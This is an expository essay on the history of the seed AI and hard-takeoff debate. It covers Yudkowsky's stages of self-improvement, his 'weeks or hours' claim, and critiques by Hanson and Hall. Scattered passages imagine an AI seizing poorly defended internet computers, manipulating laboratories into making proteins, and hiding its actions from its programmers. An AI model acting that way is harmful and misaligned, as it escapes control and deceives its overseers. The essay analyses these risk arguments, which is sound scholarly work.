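Some readers thought the idea was circular. In July 1999 one wrote that optimising your code to get better at optimising your code had a circular and empty feel. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would improve its code with several modules, such as one for analysing causes and another for combining parts into designs, rather than a single module for that purpose. Each would also be used for things other than programming. If the AI used its design skill to rewrite the module that analyses causes, it would understand causes better in every subject, including its own code. He gave a similar reply in an endnote to the 2002 paper. His reply answers the objection that the loop is empty, though the gain from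 each pass could still be tiny.

### A memory search, stage by stage

Yudkowsky described the development of a seed AI in stages, which he called epochs. He listed separate epochs for how well the AI understands its own code, how far one improvement leads to others, how much of the work it does, and how intelligent it is overall.

A routine that searches the AI's memory is one example for the first list. Suppose the AI has stored ten thousand solved problems. When the AI encounters a new problem, the routine looks for the most similar stored one.

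At the first stage, the AI works on its code like an optimizing compiler. It can make the routine faster without changing the method. If the routine measures the length of the new problem before each of its ten thousand comparisons, the AI can make it measure once and keep the result. The routine still makes the same comparisons and returns the same answer. Yudkowsky did not count this as understanding in any real sense.

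At the second stage, the AI has a simple idea of what a piece of code is for. His example was the stack, a store from which a program takes back the item it added last. A programmer can build a stack from an array, where the items sit side by side in memory, or from a linked list, where each item holds the address of the next. An AI at this stage would know that both serve the same purpose. In the memory search, instead of checking all ten thousand problems, it could use an index that finds the same answer in a few dozen comparisons. He wrote in 2002 that even this was beyond existing AI, at least if the AI had to work it out for itself.

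At the third stage, the AI can connect its code with the usefulness of the results. This is the first stage at which it can invent an algorithm and test it. It might record how quickly a routine returns a stored problem and how often that problem helps to solve the new one. Suppose the routine matches problems by their words and helps in 30 cases out of 100. The AI could write another that matches them by what they require, try it on the same hundred cases, and find that it helps in only 20. Yudkowsky stressed that an AI able to invent algorithms might not invent good ones, let alone better ones than its programmers.

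At the fourth stage, the AI understands intelligence as a product of the whole system and can trace it down to particular code and data. It might discover that it files each problem under whatever it noticed first, so that no search routine could find the useful ones. It could then add a process that refiles each solved problem under the idea that solved it and changes how later memories form. Again, Yudkowsky did not assume that the invention would be an improvement.

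The second list describes what happens after an improvement. At first, the AI has a few fixed routines and runs out of things to do, like the compiler that compiles itself. Yudkowsky had given the same explanation in September 1999 for the modest results of a self-improving program by Mike Perry.

The AI searches for improvements roughly as a chess program searches for moves, and it finds more of them with more computing power. The computing needed rises steeply as the AI looks further ahead. If it can make ten possible changes at each step, there are a thousand sequences of three changes to test and a million sequences of six.

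At the third stage of this list, Yudkowsky expected the AI to know of many small improvements it could make at any time. It would usually still be working through them when the programmers made it more intelligent, which would let it find new ones. Its own changes would not be powerful enough to do this until the fourth stage, and then only sometimes. In the example, a better memory search would then do more than save time. It would let the AI remember an old solution that it used to miss, and that solution would suggest a kind of routine the AI could not have thought of before.

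### From the programmers' work to the AI's

At the start, a programmer with the AI achieves no more than a programmer with an ordinary compiler. Then the AI begins to improve a handful of its components, which leads to a process for which Yudkowsky introduced the term "self-encapsulation". Once the AI has rewritten its memory search, it is partly responsible for how that routine works. If the programmers later make the AI more intelligent, it can improve the routine again. This second round of improvement may or may not lead to a third.

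How much a more intelligent AI can improve itself depends on how much of itself it has already rewritten. Suppose it has 100 equally important components and has rewritten two of them. The programmers make it more intelligent, and it now makes each of those two 10 per cent better. The whole system gains about 0.2 per cent, which will hardly help with another round of improvement. If it had rewritten 80 components, the same increase in intelligence would bring a gain of 8 per cent. While the number of rewritten components is small, Yudkowsky wrote, the AI's work on itself is useful only as a measure of progress and does not significantly speed up the project.

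In the third stage, the AI may do a large share of the work, and may even depend on its own programming to keep running, but progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more time, because there are many of them or the AI thinks slowly.

The list ends with the programmers still doing more than the AI. In the obvious next stages, the AI does as much as the programmers and then more. Yudkowsky named these stages only afterwards, and wrote that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo. He also named open-ended self-improvement, the point beyond which progress can continue without human programmers.

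His list for overall intelligence also stops below the human level. A tool-level AI does what its programmers directly specify, or learns in a single domain by a method they chose. A prehuman AI has some parts of a mind and sometimes behaves like one. An infrahuman AI has the same kind of intelligence as a person but substantially less of it. He suggested testing for this level by checking whether people who talk to the AI recognise that they are talking to a mind.

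An AI might outdo its programmers at some tasks long before it matched them in general. Compilers already generate most low-level code. A good programmer can sometimes write a short, critical passage better, but compilers usually have the advantage because they do more tedious work than any person would.

### What a machine might do better

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have several advantages over people, and the most important for programming was a built-in sense for code, which he had called a "codic cortex" in earlier notes. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he intended the analogy with the visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would notice low-level features of code, then middle-level ones, then high-level ones, but it would not turn goals into designs. Other parts of the AI would decide what to do about the features it noticed.

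A later post, *Sensory modality for code*, starts with an easier case, a vision system for robot football. The software has to find the ball and the robots in a stream of signals from a camera above the pitch. In the memory search, the signals would be single instructions. The AI might first pick out a comparison, then a loop that repeats it, and then recognise the whole as a search.

In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested that the sense for code might cover everything from a simplified language for teaching the AI to the machine code of its own hardware. He thought an AI with this sense might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs. This is plausible for finding bugs and inefficiencies in existing code. It is less clear for designing new code, because an AI that perceived its code perfectly would still have to decide what to write, much as most people can see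 but cannot paint well.

The AI's second advantage would be serial speed, or how fast it can take one step after another. A neuron signals at most about 200 times a second, which limits human thought to about 200 successive steps a second. Chips in 2002 could perform billions. But the brain performs far more operations at once. Yudkowsky counted each signal at a synapse, a connection between neurons, as roughly one arithmetical operation, so 10¹⁴ synapses signalling 200 times a second would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A chip that performed two billion operations a second would need almost four months to do what the brain does in one second. He therefore claimed the advantage mainly for simple, routine thinking, such as checking thousands of test results in turn. He thought that with enough hardware or efficient enough code, all of the AI's thinking might be faster than a person's.

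An AI could also add hardware. In the five million years from Australopithecus to modern humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to that of other primates. Yudkowsky calculated that computing power, doubling every 18 months, grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an important result might get there sooner, because it could attract money and rent hundreds of times as much computing power. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. More machines would let the memory search look through more problems in the same time, but would not make it better at telling which ones were relevant.

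A project might use all that hardware for one large mind instead of several small ones. In 1998 More had argued that a community of people could achieve much the same as a single fast thinker. Yudkowsky now wrote that people cooperate on hard problems because no individual brain can grow beyond a certain size. He considered one person's advantage over six chimpanzees much greater than six people's advantage over one person.

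The fourth advantage was an AI's access to its own workings. People can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons, and they cannot watch a memory form or choose how their brains store a concept. An AI could record every step of a failed memory search, find the stored detail that led the search to the wrong problem, and correct it.

Yudkowsky also expected machines to lack desires that evolution gave people and that now work against them. "Coding a Transhuman AI" had made a stronger claim, that a synthetic mind could run human civilization without political dead ends or the tendency to rationalize. Jim Fehlinger, in a message that Yudkowsky answered in April 2001, objected that this was profoundly out of step with recent thinking. In the 2002 paper Yudkowsky gave more modest examples, writing that if we had access to our own source code, we would enjoy lettuce and the treadmill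 and turn down our boredom when doing our taxes.

Ordinary programs don't get bored or lose their place in a long task, but Yudkowsky warned that a real AI might not inherit these strengths, since it would be no more a computer program than a person is a cell. People also had advantages besides raw computing power. Their brains had built-in support for recognising patterns, and evolution had probably refined the simpler levels of their design more than a programming team could.

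### The ladder and the dominoes

Even an AI with all these advantages might stop improving. Yudkowsky returned to the ladder from his argument with Hanson and asked whether an AI on one rung could see enough improvements to reach the next. Suppose a better memory search lets the AI see forty further changes to its code, and it makes them all. It continues only if those changes make it intelligent enough to see a new set. If it falls slightly short, it stops after forty real improvements and waits for a programmer, so two AIs that differ very little at first could end up far apart in intelligence.

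He also compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. The contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI* that Yudkowsky (1998) sent to the Extropians already had a heading for "domino enhancement". One improvement can trigger others, which can trigger more, and its total effect includes them all. People may have a sense of what a single improvement does, but the total depends on how the dominoes are arranged, since the first may fall alone, knock over a few others or bring down the whole row.

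The image of a row of dominoes shows why the size of the first improvement is a poor guide to the total. It also makes a long run of improvements seem easier than it may be, because the dominoes are already set up and each needs about the same push as the last. A seed AI would have to find its improvements as it went, and later ones might be harder.

The paper gives no estimate of how long self-improvement would take. Yudkowsky wrote, "We have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", and added that we also have no idea how fast progress would be after that point.

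He was more confident that a seed AI was possible, provided that people could build a general intelligence. He allowed that some barrier might prevent people from designing a thinking being, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can specify one. But if programmers did build a human-equivalent AI, he argued, it would be absurd to say that the AI could never learn to do what they had done and improve its own source code. This is a strong argument that such an AI could join the project as one more capable programmer. It leaves open the earlier question of whether the AI's improvements would make enough further improvements possible for the process to continue without people.

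### What was planned and what was built

In August 2001, Yudkowsky posted an order of work based on "General Intelligence and Seed AI". The AI's parts would first have to work separately, then produce one prearranged thought together. The project would then divide into three tracks: getting the AI to form concepts, to combine them into thoughts, and to let one thought lead to another.

The track for concepts begins with "three billiard balls", which the programmers write by hand so that the AI can recognise three balls, recall an example and apply the idea. They work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then "number". Next they delete what they wrote for "three billiard balls" and see whether the AI can recreate it. At first they arrange every step in advance. Later they put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is obvious and useful, and leave it to form the concept itself.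 Forming "number" this way comes last, and Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely difficult.

On the second track, the AI's thoughts begin as fixed patterns with a few blanks to fill in. They grow into plans and descriptions as simple as the children's-book sentence "See Spot run", and finally become as free as ordinary sentences. On the third track, the programmers first arrange for one thought to set off another, and then the AI produces real sequences of thoughts of its own. Yudkowsky guessed that it could learn noughts and crosses at that point, even if its thoughts still came from fixed patterns and used handwritten concepts. Meanwhile, simple rules would go on improving other rules in the background without any reasoning, as they had in Eurisko.

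He divided the work into three stages. In the first, the AI acquires general intelligence, and any changes it makes to itself are unintelligent. In the second, it uses its intelligence to understand and change its own design, and eventually replaces its code in Flare, the planned programming language, with machine code it has written. In the third, people teach it until its skills reach the human level, or it gets more hardware, or both. He thought this stage would probably go faster than the others because the work would be more like teaching than programming.

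The same message defines a hard takeoff without mentioning a length of time. In a hard takeoff, the AI begins to improve itself without significant further human help and does not stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would probably begin when the AI's intelligence was humanlike in kind but still significantly below human level. For safety, however, he told designers to assume that it could begin in the first or second stage, long before the AI had mastered human skills. He believed he knew how to build enough abilities for a hard takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not rule out a takeoff before he had built them all. He wanted the structure that would keep the AI benevolent to be complete, at the latest, by the time the AI wrote its own machine code.

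None of this described a working program. In June 1999 a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had begun to build the AI. He replied that he first had to make sure there would be an Internet able to run it and a programming community able to code it. The 2001 message lists goals, and he noted that it left out quite a few things that had to happen before even the first two. In the 2002 paper, he wrote that he would try to build a mind as soon as the Institute found funding. He thanked its donors and added, "We still need to build an AI".

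By the time the paper was published, Yudkowsky no longer considered its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He explained this in a note on his website, written when the book was due in late 2006. On the same page, he described everything he had written in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself all the way to superintelligence, but he now wanted a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying. As of its last edit in 2021, LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry listed no known seed AI.

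## The claim of weeks or hours

Yudkowsky first wrote "weeks or hours" in a table in *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001. The table listed assumptions for engineers to design around, not forecasts. In December 2008 he used the same words to describe what he expected to happen. He published no calculation of the figure in the years between.

### From a design assumption to a belief

The 2001 table is based on the idea that a cautious forecaster and a cautious engineer should make different assumptions. In Yudkowsky's bridge example, the engineer plans for far more traffic than expected, while someone forecasting toll revenue should assume far less. One column of the table therefore lists cautious assumptions for a forecaster, and the other lists those for someone designing a benevolent AI.

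The forecaster assumes that an AI improves itself slowly, with human help, and must be nearly human-equivalent before it can take off. The forecaster also assumes that the AI then needs months or years to pass the human level, and that someone can always switch off the first version if it goes wrong. The designer assumes that the AI redesigns itself rapidly and alone, that this process can start in a system without general intelligence, and that it ends in superintelligence within weeks or hours. The designer also has to avoid every irrecoverable error the first time. According to a further table, designers should expect faulty hardware and fundamental philosophical mistakes by the programmers.

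Neither column is a prediction, so "months or years" was not Yudkowsky's estimate of a slow takeoff. He chose the designer's column partly because of the stakes. An AI that controls traffic endangers a few million drivers, while an AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of people and the whole human future. By strict arithmetic, he wrote, a 0.1 per cent chance of the powerful AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic-control AI. He did not follow the arithmetic strictly, but he thought designers should consider the stakes as well as the odds. This is a good reason to plan for a very fast takeoff even if one thinks it unlikely, so it is not evidence that one will happen.

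A few pages later, he called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely outcome but gave no figure for how long it would take. Readers could easily read the two passages together, especially since the glossary defines a hard takeoff as one that takes days or hours, but he gave no reason there why "ultrarapid" should mean three weeks rather than six months. In a paper the following year, he wrote that the speed is unknown.

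In the 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast", and gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason. He did not say how long the increase would take. He said he assumed large jumps because it was cautious to do so, because the assumption discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and because he thought such jumps probable. He declined to offer narrow confidence intervals. He wrote that if slow improvement had been the more dangerous case, he would have wanted plans that could cope with an AI staying near the human level for years.

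The chapter mentions a week only as Yudkowsky's guess at how long an AI might take to get from solving protein folding to having nanotechnology. He imagined the AI emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuading or paying someone to mix the vials that arrive. Like his estimate from 2000, this one starts with an AI that can already do what no human scientist can.

Yudkowsky finally gave the timescale as his own forecast on 1 December 2008, during his blog debate with Hanson. The day before, Hanson had summarised Yudkowsky's view as an AI going from much stupider to much smarter than people in less than a week, and had called this speed the hardest part to believe. Yudkowsky replied that he did expect a fast, local increase in capability at some point, and he defined "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades. He expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else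 around and soon be able to produce technology that would take people decades, probably including nanotechnology. His definition doesn't mention months, and hours hardly fit a rise that includes nanotechnology, since he suggested that the AI might order custom proteins with a 72-hour turnaround.

Yudkowsky weakened the claim almost at once. On 2 December he wrote that he would make only qualitative predictions about a hard takeoff, because jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls would all feed back into the process and no mathematics could predict its course quantitatively. A reader objected that, in that case, he could not accept an hour or a day and rule out six months. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how narrow a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought human timescales were a similarly narrow gap. A week later,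 in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, Yudkowsky (2008) developed this into his main argument for a short takeoff.

On 10 December Hanson guessed that for an AI to go from insignificance to dominating the world, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. That is over sixty doublings, or one about every two and a half hours if they all happened within a week. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement (7 to 20 doublings) to reach nanotechnology, and more after that.

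The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his positions without defending them. He thought it likely that a takeoff, if one happened, could be what people would call fast. But he added, within ten days of his clearest statement of "weeks or hours", that his core argument did not require a one-week takeoff and would work equally well with a two-year one.

### What the durations measure

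The table lists the durations Yudkowsky gave between 1996 and 2008, along with two texts in which he gave none for the rise itself.

| Text | Starting point | End point | Length | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staring into the Singularity" (announced 1996, later revised) | Human-equivalent AIs take over chip design | Unlimited speed | 4 years | Derivation |
| *Singularity Analysis* (1998) | AI stalls at the human level | Stall ends | 10 years at most | Belief |
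| Reply to Hanson, 27 September 1998 | One model of AI starts to run | It reaches its full potential | A few hours at most, unless it bogs down for centuries | Belief |
| *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) | AI far more intelligent than people | Nanotechnology | A couple of hours to a couple of weeks | Belief |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, table (2001) | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence | Weeks or hours | Planning assumption |
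| *Creating Friendly AI*, glossary (2001) | Prehuman or human-equivalent AI | Far beyond human | Days or hours | Definition |
| *Levels of Organization* (written 2002, published 2007) | Open-ended self-improvement | None given | None given | Speed unknown |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter (2008), rise in intelligence | None given | None given | "Extremely fast" | Belief that it might happen |
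| Same chapter, technology | AI solves protein folding | Nanotechnology | About a week | Belief |
| Blog post, 1 December 2008 | "Some point" in AI development | Far smarter than anything else, probably with nanotechnology | Weeks or hours | Belief |
| *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (9 December 2008) | Below human level | Above human level | Under a week or over a century | Derivation, which he called naive |
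| Reply to Hanson, 10 December 2008 | Work on the AI | Critical point | Some number of years | Belief |
| *What I Think, If Not Why* (11 December 2008) | AI can keep improving itself | Near the limits of its hardware | A week, though two years would do | Belief |

Many of these figures can be true of the same AI. A program might begin to change its own code and need three years of help from programmers before it can continue alone. It might then pass the human level five days later, become superintelligent six hours after that, and have nanotechnology in another week. Someone could correctly say that its rise took three years, five days or six hours, depending on the starting point. To compare two forecasts, a reader has to know where each begins and ends.

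Readers noticed this in 2008. One complained in the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* that he and others kept saying the climb to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and that Yudkowsky kept replying that the climb must eventually become much faster. The reader pointed out that both could be right. By 10 December Yudkowsky was allowing for years of work before the critical point, so the two may have disagreed less about the early climb than the argument suggested.

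The length of a takeoff still matters because it affects how much time people have to respond. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson wrote that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Another reader thought that the AI would look unimpressive for most of that time. Steady doubling supports this view. If an AI's ability grew a millionfold over two years, in 20 evenly spaced doublings, it would have only about a thousandth of its final ability after the first year. Other people might see it then without recognising what it was about to become. If the takeoff lasted only a week, they would have no time to react even if they recognised it.

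### Why human timescales might not matter

Yudkowsky used "antiprediction" to mean a prediction that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small set of outcomes. His example was a man interviewed about a new lottery who put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. "You will not win" may sound to this man like a strong claim, but it covers almost every possible draw. Similarly, a viewer used to television aliens may be surprised to hear that real ones would not look human, though human bodies are only a few of the many possible kinds.

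Yudkowsky argued that the number of steps an AI needs for its takeoff could lie anywhere in an enormous range. A 2-gigahertz processor performs two billion steps a second, or about 10¹⁵ in a week and almost 10¹⁹ in a century. Because the interval between those two figures is a small part of the range, he concluded that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. If it needs more than a century, a faster AI will overtake it. He had made a less exact version of this argument to Hanson in 1998, when he said that a pace that looked steady to people would be a remarkable coincidence.

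The argument depends on how wide a range of takeoff lengths is considered. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale that runs from the Planck time, the shortest interval to which current physics gives a clear meaning, to the age of the universe. That scale covers about 61 factors of ten, and the stretch from a week to a century covers 3.7 of them. If each factor of ten is equally likely, a takeoff has about a 6 per cent chance of falling in that stretch. But a 2 gigahertz processor needs half a nanosecond for a single step, so most of the times on this scale are too short for a takeoff. If the possible lengths run from one hour to a thousand years, and each factor of ten is again equally likely, a takeoff lasting between a week and a century becomes the most likely result, because that stretch covers more than half of the range.

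Even with the wider range, the argument does not favour the short side. A reader made this point in *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman in less than a week?* when LessWrong reran the post in December 2012. The reader wrote that an antiprediction would be "less than a week or more than a century", and that choosing less than a week takes further evidence. Yudkowsky's remark about overtaking is a partial answer, since the fastest successful AI will finish first, but that AI could still need ten years if no other AI is faster.

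Another reader, commenting on *What I Think, If Not Why*, asked why one should not antipredict that no AI will take off, since most self-modifying programs do not. Yudkowsky called the question reasonable and referred the reader to his earlier posts. The antiprediction therefore assumes that a takeoff happens, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from his other arguments.

### Faster thinking and more hardware

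One of those arguments was that machines take successive steps far faster than neurons. Yudkowsky had granted in 2002 that a brain does far more at once than any chip, but in his post of 2 December 2008 he tried to play down that fact, citing a rule of thumb in neuroscience called the hundred-step rule. If a person recognises a face in about half a second, the neurons involved have time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must run a great many short processes in parallel.

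Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel activity helped the brain cope with slow neurons. The brain might look up stored results because it has no time to work them out. A computer that could take millions of steps in the same half second might not need such a large store. A medium-sized cluster might then think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. If he was right, a human-equivalent AI could be very fast from its first day. However, he offered this as a guess about the brain. The hundred-step rule shows that the brain works in parallel, but it doesn't show that a serial machine could do the same work with less computing power.

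In the same post Yudkowsky wrote that a successful AI might also spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He imagined an AI that ran on a thousand processors and had already thought of many improvements to itself, but would need fifty years to make them. It could study the software of badly defended computers on the Internet and take them over, or it could find a product with almost unlimited demand, sell it, and rent computers with the proceeds.

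How much this would help depends on how well the program uses the extra machines. Yudkowsky suggested that for a program of middling sophistication, ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve itself only ten times as fast. At that rate, the hardware alone would cut the fifty years of work in his example to five. He expected the gain to grow, because each later improvement would run on all the new machines and would help more in finding the next. But cutting the time to weeks would require many of these improvements in quick succession.

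### A budget of thought and tests

For a takeoff to happen within weeks, two periods would together have to fit within that time. The first is the amount of thinking that has to happen in sequence, divided by the speed of the thinker. The second is the time needed for any tests that have to follow one another because each depends on the result of the last.

Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes 100 years of serial thought, measured at a human pace, and 100 tests of one day each.

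| Speed of thought (person = 1) | Time for 100 years of thought | Time with 100 one-day tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 10 years 100 days |
| 100 | 1 year | 1 year 100 days |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | 136.5 days |
| 10,000 | 3.65 days | 103.65 days |
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 100 days |

An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would easily finish within the time Yudkowsky claimed if it didn't have to run the tests. A 2-gigahertz processor would reach that speed even if it needed a thousand operations to do the work of one neural step. But the tests keep the total at 100 days or more, however fast the AI thinks. If it had to finish within two weeks, an AI at that speed would have time for about ten one-day tests or about 250 one-hour tests, run one after another.

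Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need few tests. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that it should do more than a person while using less data and less computing, though it would still need some data. Many tests of a program consist of running it, so faster machines shorten them, and an AI could run several at once if none depended on another's result. Tests in the physical world are harder to shorten. If a laboratory takes 72 hours to deliver a protein, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait 72 hours.

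He also thought the research could take less thinking. People spend much of their time chasing false leads, clinging to bad ideas or doing something else, and on 10 December 2008 he estimated that avoiding this would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. At that rate, the 100 years of thought would take 36.5 days even without faster hardware. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. In any case, most false leads look false only afterwards, so even a very efficient researcher would have to follow some.

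The figure of 100 years is only an example, and nobody in this debate knew the real one. If the work were instead like that of a whole research field, with a thousand people each thinking for twenty years, a single AI at 10,000 times human speed would need two years. Several copies would finish sooner if they could divide the work, but not if each step had to wait for the one before. A fast enough AI that needs little experimental feedback could finish in weeks, but faster thinking alone does not make that likely.

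### The duration after 2008

In 2021 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual change. Christiano argued that before any AI does something very well, another will do it slightly less well. Yudkowsky agreed that before an AI could hide its actions completely from its programmers, an earlier one could hide 95 per cent of their meaning, but said the gap might be only two hours. That gap is between two levels of one ability, so it is not an estimate of how long a whole takeoff would last.

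In the same exchange he said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time before its use went on bureaucracy. He thought such delays would continue until an AI was capable enough to get around them. Thinking is therefore a small part of the budget for a vaccine. An AI might get around an office that is slow to approve a trial, but it would still have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

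Later summaries of the dispute give different lengths for the takeoff. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes a hard takeoff as a jump from relatively unimpressive to strongly superhuman AI, perhaps within a few hours. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Yudkowsky expects it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts to measure. Alexander's version fits the 2008 writings better because it allows for the years of work before the critical point.

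Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the argument from serial speed in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if it needed a thousand operations to replace one firing of a neuron. At that speed, a century of thought would take less than four days, not counting time spent waiting for experimental results.

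## The case for slower and more widely shared progress

In the estimates of weeks or hours, one AI works through a problem alone. Yudkowsky's critics compared that AI with everyone else working on the same problem in laboratories, firms and markets. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, growth is very fast and a single project has most of it. J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology researcher, doubted both claims. Hanson expected growth faster than any in history and denied only that one project would keep it to itself.

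### The bootstrap fallacy

The hope of a machine that improves itself is as old as AI research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) starts earlier, with Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an adult mind directly. He suggested writing a child's mind and teaching it instead. Hall estimated that the teaching would take less than 1 per cent of the effort.

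Researchers spent the next half-century trying to build something of the kind, but every attempt stalled at a disappointing level. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their makers had defined, and more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Lenat's Eurisko and its predecessor AM came closest, but both stopped making progress. Automatic programming, in which programs write other programs, was a strong branch of AI until about 1980 and then largely disappeared. Genetic programming, its one strong survivor, reached the same limit on complexity. Many researchers concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit and called the contrary belief the bootstrap fallacy.

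Hall gave two more arguments on their side. One is that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and that people do not experience runaway self-improvement either. The other is about inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of conclusion over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and weakening it makes learning more general but too slow for large problems. If every learner faces this tradeoff, none can be both general and useful.

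Hall did not accept the researchers' conclusion. He asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can go on improving itself indefinitely. If people can make an AI as able as a person, that AI can presumably make another like itself, but it may never make a better one, so building an equal does not demonstrate universality. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a human-equivalent AI could surely learn to do what its programmers had done. His argument has a gap, because repeating their work would bring the AI only up to the level it already had.

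Hall's best evidence that universality exists was the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and gets set in his ways, but there is no visible limit to what science as a whole can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could in principle be one member of a similar community of machines. Hall also cited evolution, which searches and builds much as AM did. It should therefore have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. He inferred that some technique keeps the search manageable as the structures grow more complex, and that programmers might find it.

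The fifty years of failure are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Hall thought the failures came from systems below the universal level and that people had generalised too far from them. Yudkowsky's theory also predicts these failures, since he expected programs such as Eurisko to stall before they could redesign their own architecture. The failures show that the threshold is hard to reach, but not what happens to a program that crosses it.

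### One more scientist

Hall expected AI to cross the threshold of universality slowly because he placed it high. He suspected that the average person falls just short of it, and that a self-improving AI would need the ability of a research scientist. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of such AIs, because a single mind may get permanently stuck in one way of thinking. New theories often come from someone working against the orthodoxy of a field, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. A community contains people with many different biases, and one of those biases will eventually suit the problem.

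This resembles More's 1998 objection. Yudkowsky answered More that one larger mind beats several small ones, but this does not address Hall's worry about habit, which also applies to large minds.

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, since automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Later someone would build an AI capable of computer science, and it would "simply add one more scientist to the existing field". If the field already had a thousand researchers, its capacity would rise by 0.1 per cent. Hall expected a perceptible acceleration only when the AIs' combined work began to rival that of the human researchers. Before then, he thought, a well-publicised breakthrough would speed up progress more by attracting money and talented people than through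 the AI's own research.

In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler objected to Hall's argument on the grounds that programs can be copied, although he, like Hall, doubted a sudden takeoff. A university needs decades to produce a second expert, but a project with one expert AI can run a thousand copies as soon as it has enough machines.

In 2007 those machines were very expensive. Hall estimated that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that it would take all of one machine's capacity to match roughly one normal human intelligence. Running a thousand copies was therefore out of the question. But he expected that ten years later, hardware of the same cost would run the same AI a thousand times as fast. It could then produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. That requires computing power to double every year.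 If it doubles every two years, the gain over ten years is only 32-fold, and a thousandfold gain takes twenty years.

Hall forecast that a full decade would pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people, and that no one person or group would control the process. He allowed that progress might be faster if Minsky was right that a much simplified version of the brain could still think, and if a researcher found a simple, universal learning algorithm with strong feedback. An ordinary office computer might then be powerful enough, so the algorithm would have plenty of hardware to run on. Hall thought Minsky was closer to the truth than most of the field recognised, but he expected that any AI capable of runaway improvement would still need to do a great deal of computationally demanding search.

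He also made an economic argument in "Engineering Utopia", a paper he gave in 2008 at a workshop following AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. An AI has to earn its living, he argued, so it can devote only a small part of its resources to improving itself. It would also do better to buy its chips than to make them. The AI might get better at making chips, but so would Intel, which had a long head start and could concentrate on chips. An AI that was good at software should sell software and buy hardware with the proceeds.

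The principle behind this is comparative advantage, which Hall illustrated in his book with two neighbours. In an hour, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys, and Joe can make one of either. You both work for eight hours. You make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him twelve widgets for all of them. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe finishes with twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. The trade helps you both, even though you are faster than Joe at making both goods.

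The example shows why an advanced AI might go on trading with people, but not that people would stay close to it in wealth or ability, since you end the day with five times as many goods as Joe. Tyler raised two further objections. A superintelligent AI might earn so much that even a small share of its income would pay for an enormous research budget, and if Intel improved too slowly, the AI might lose patience and overtake Intel. According to prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, Hall himself thought that AIs would trade with people only while AIs were few, and would eventually trade just among themselves and advance well ahead of people.

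### A company that improves its own tools

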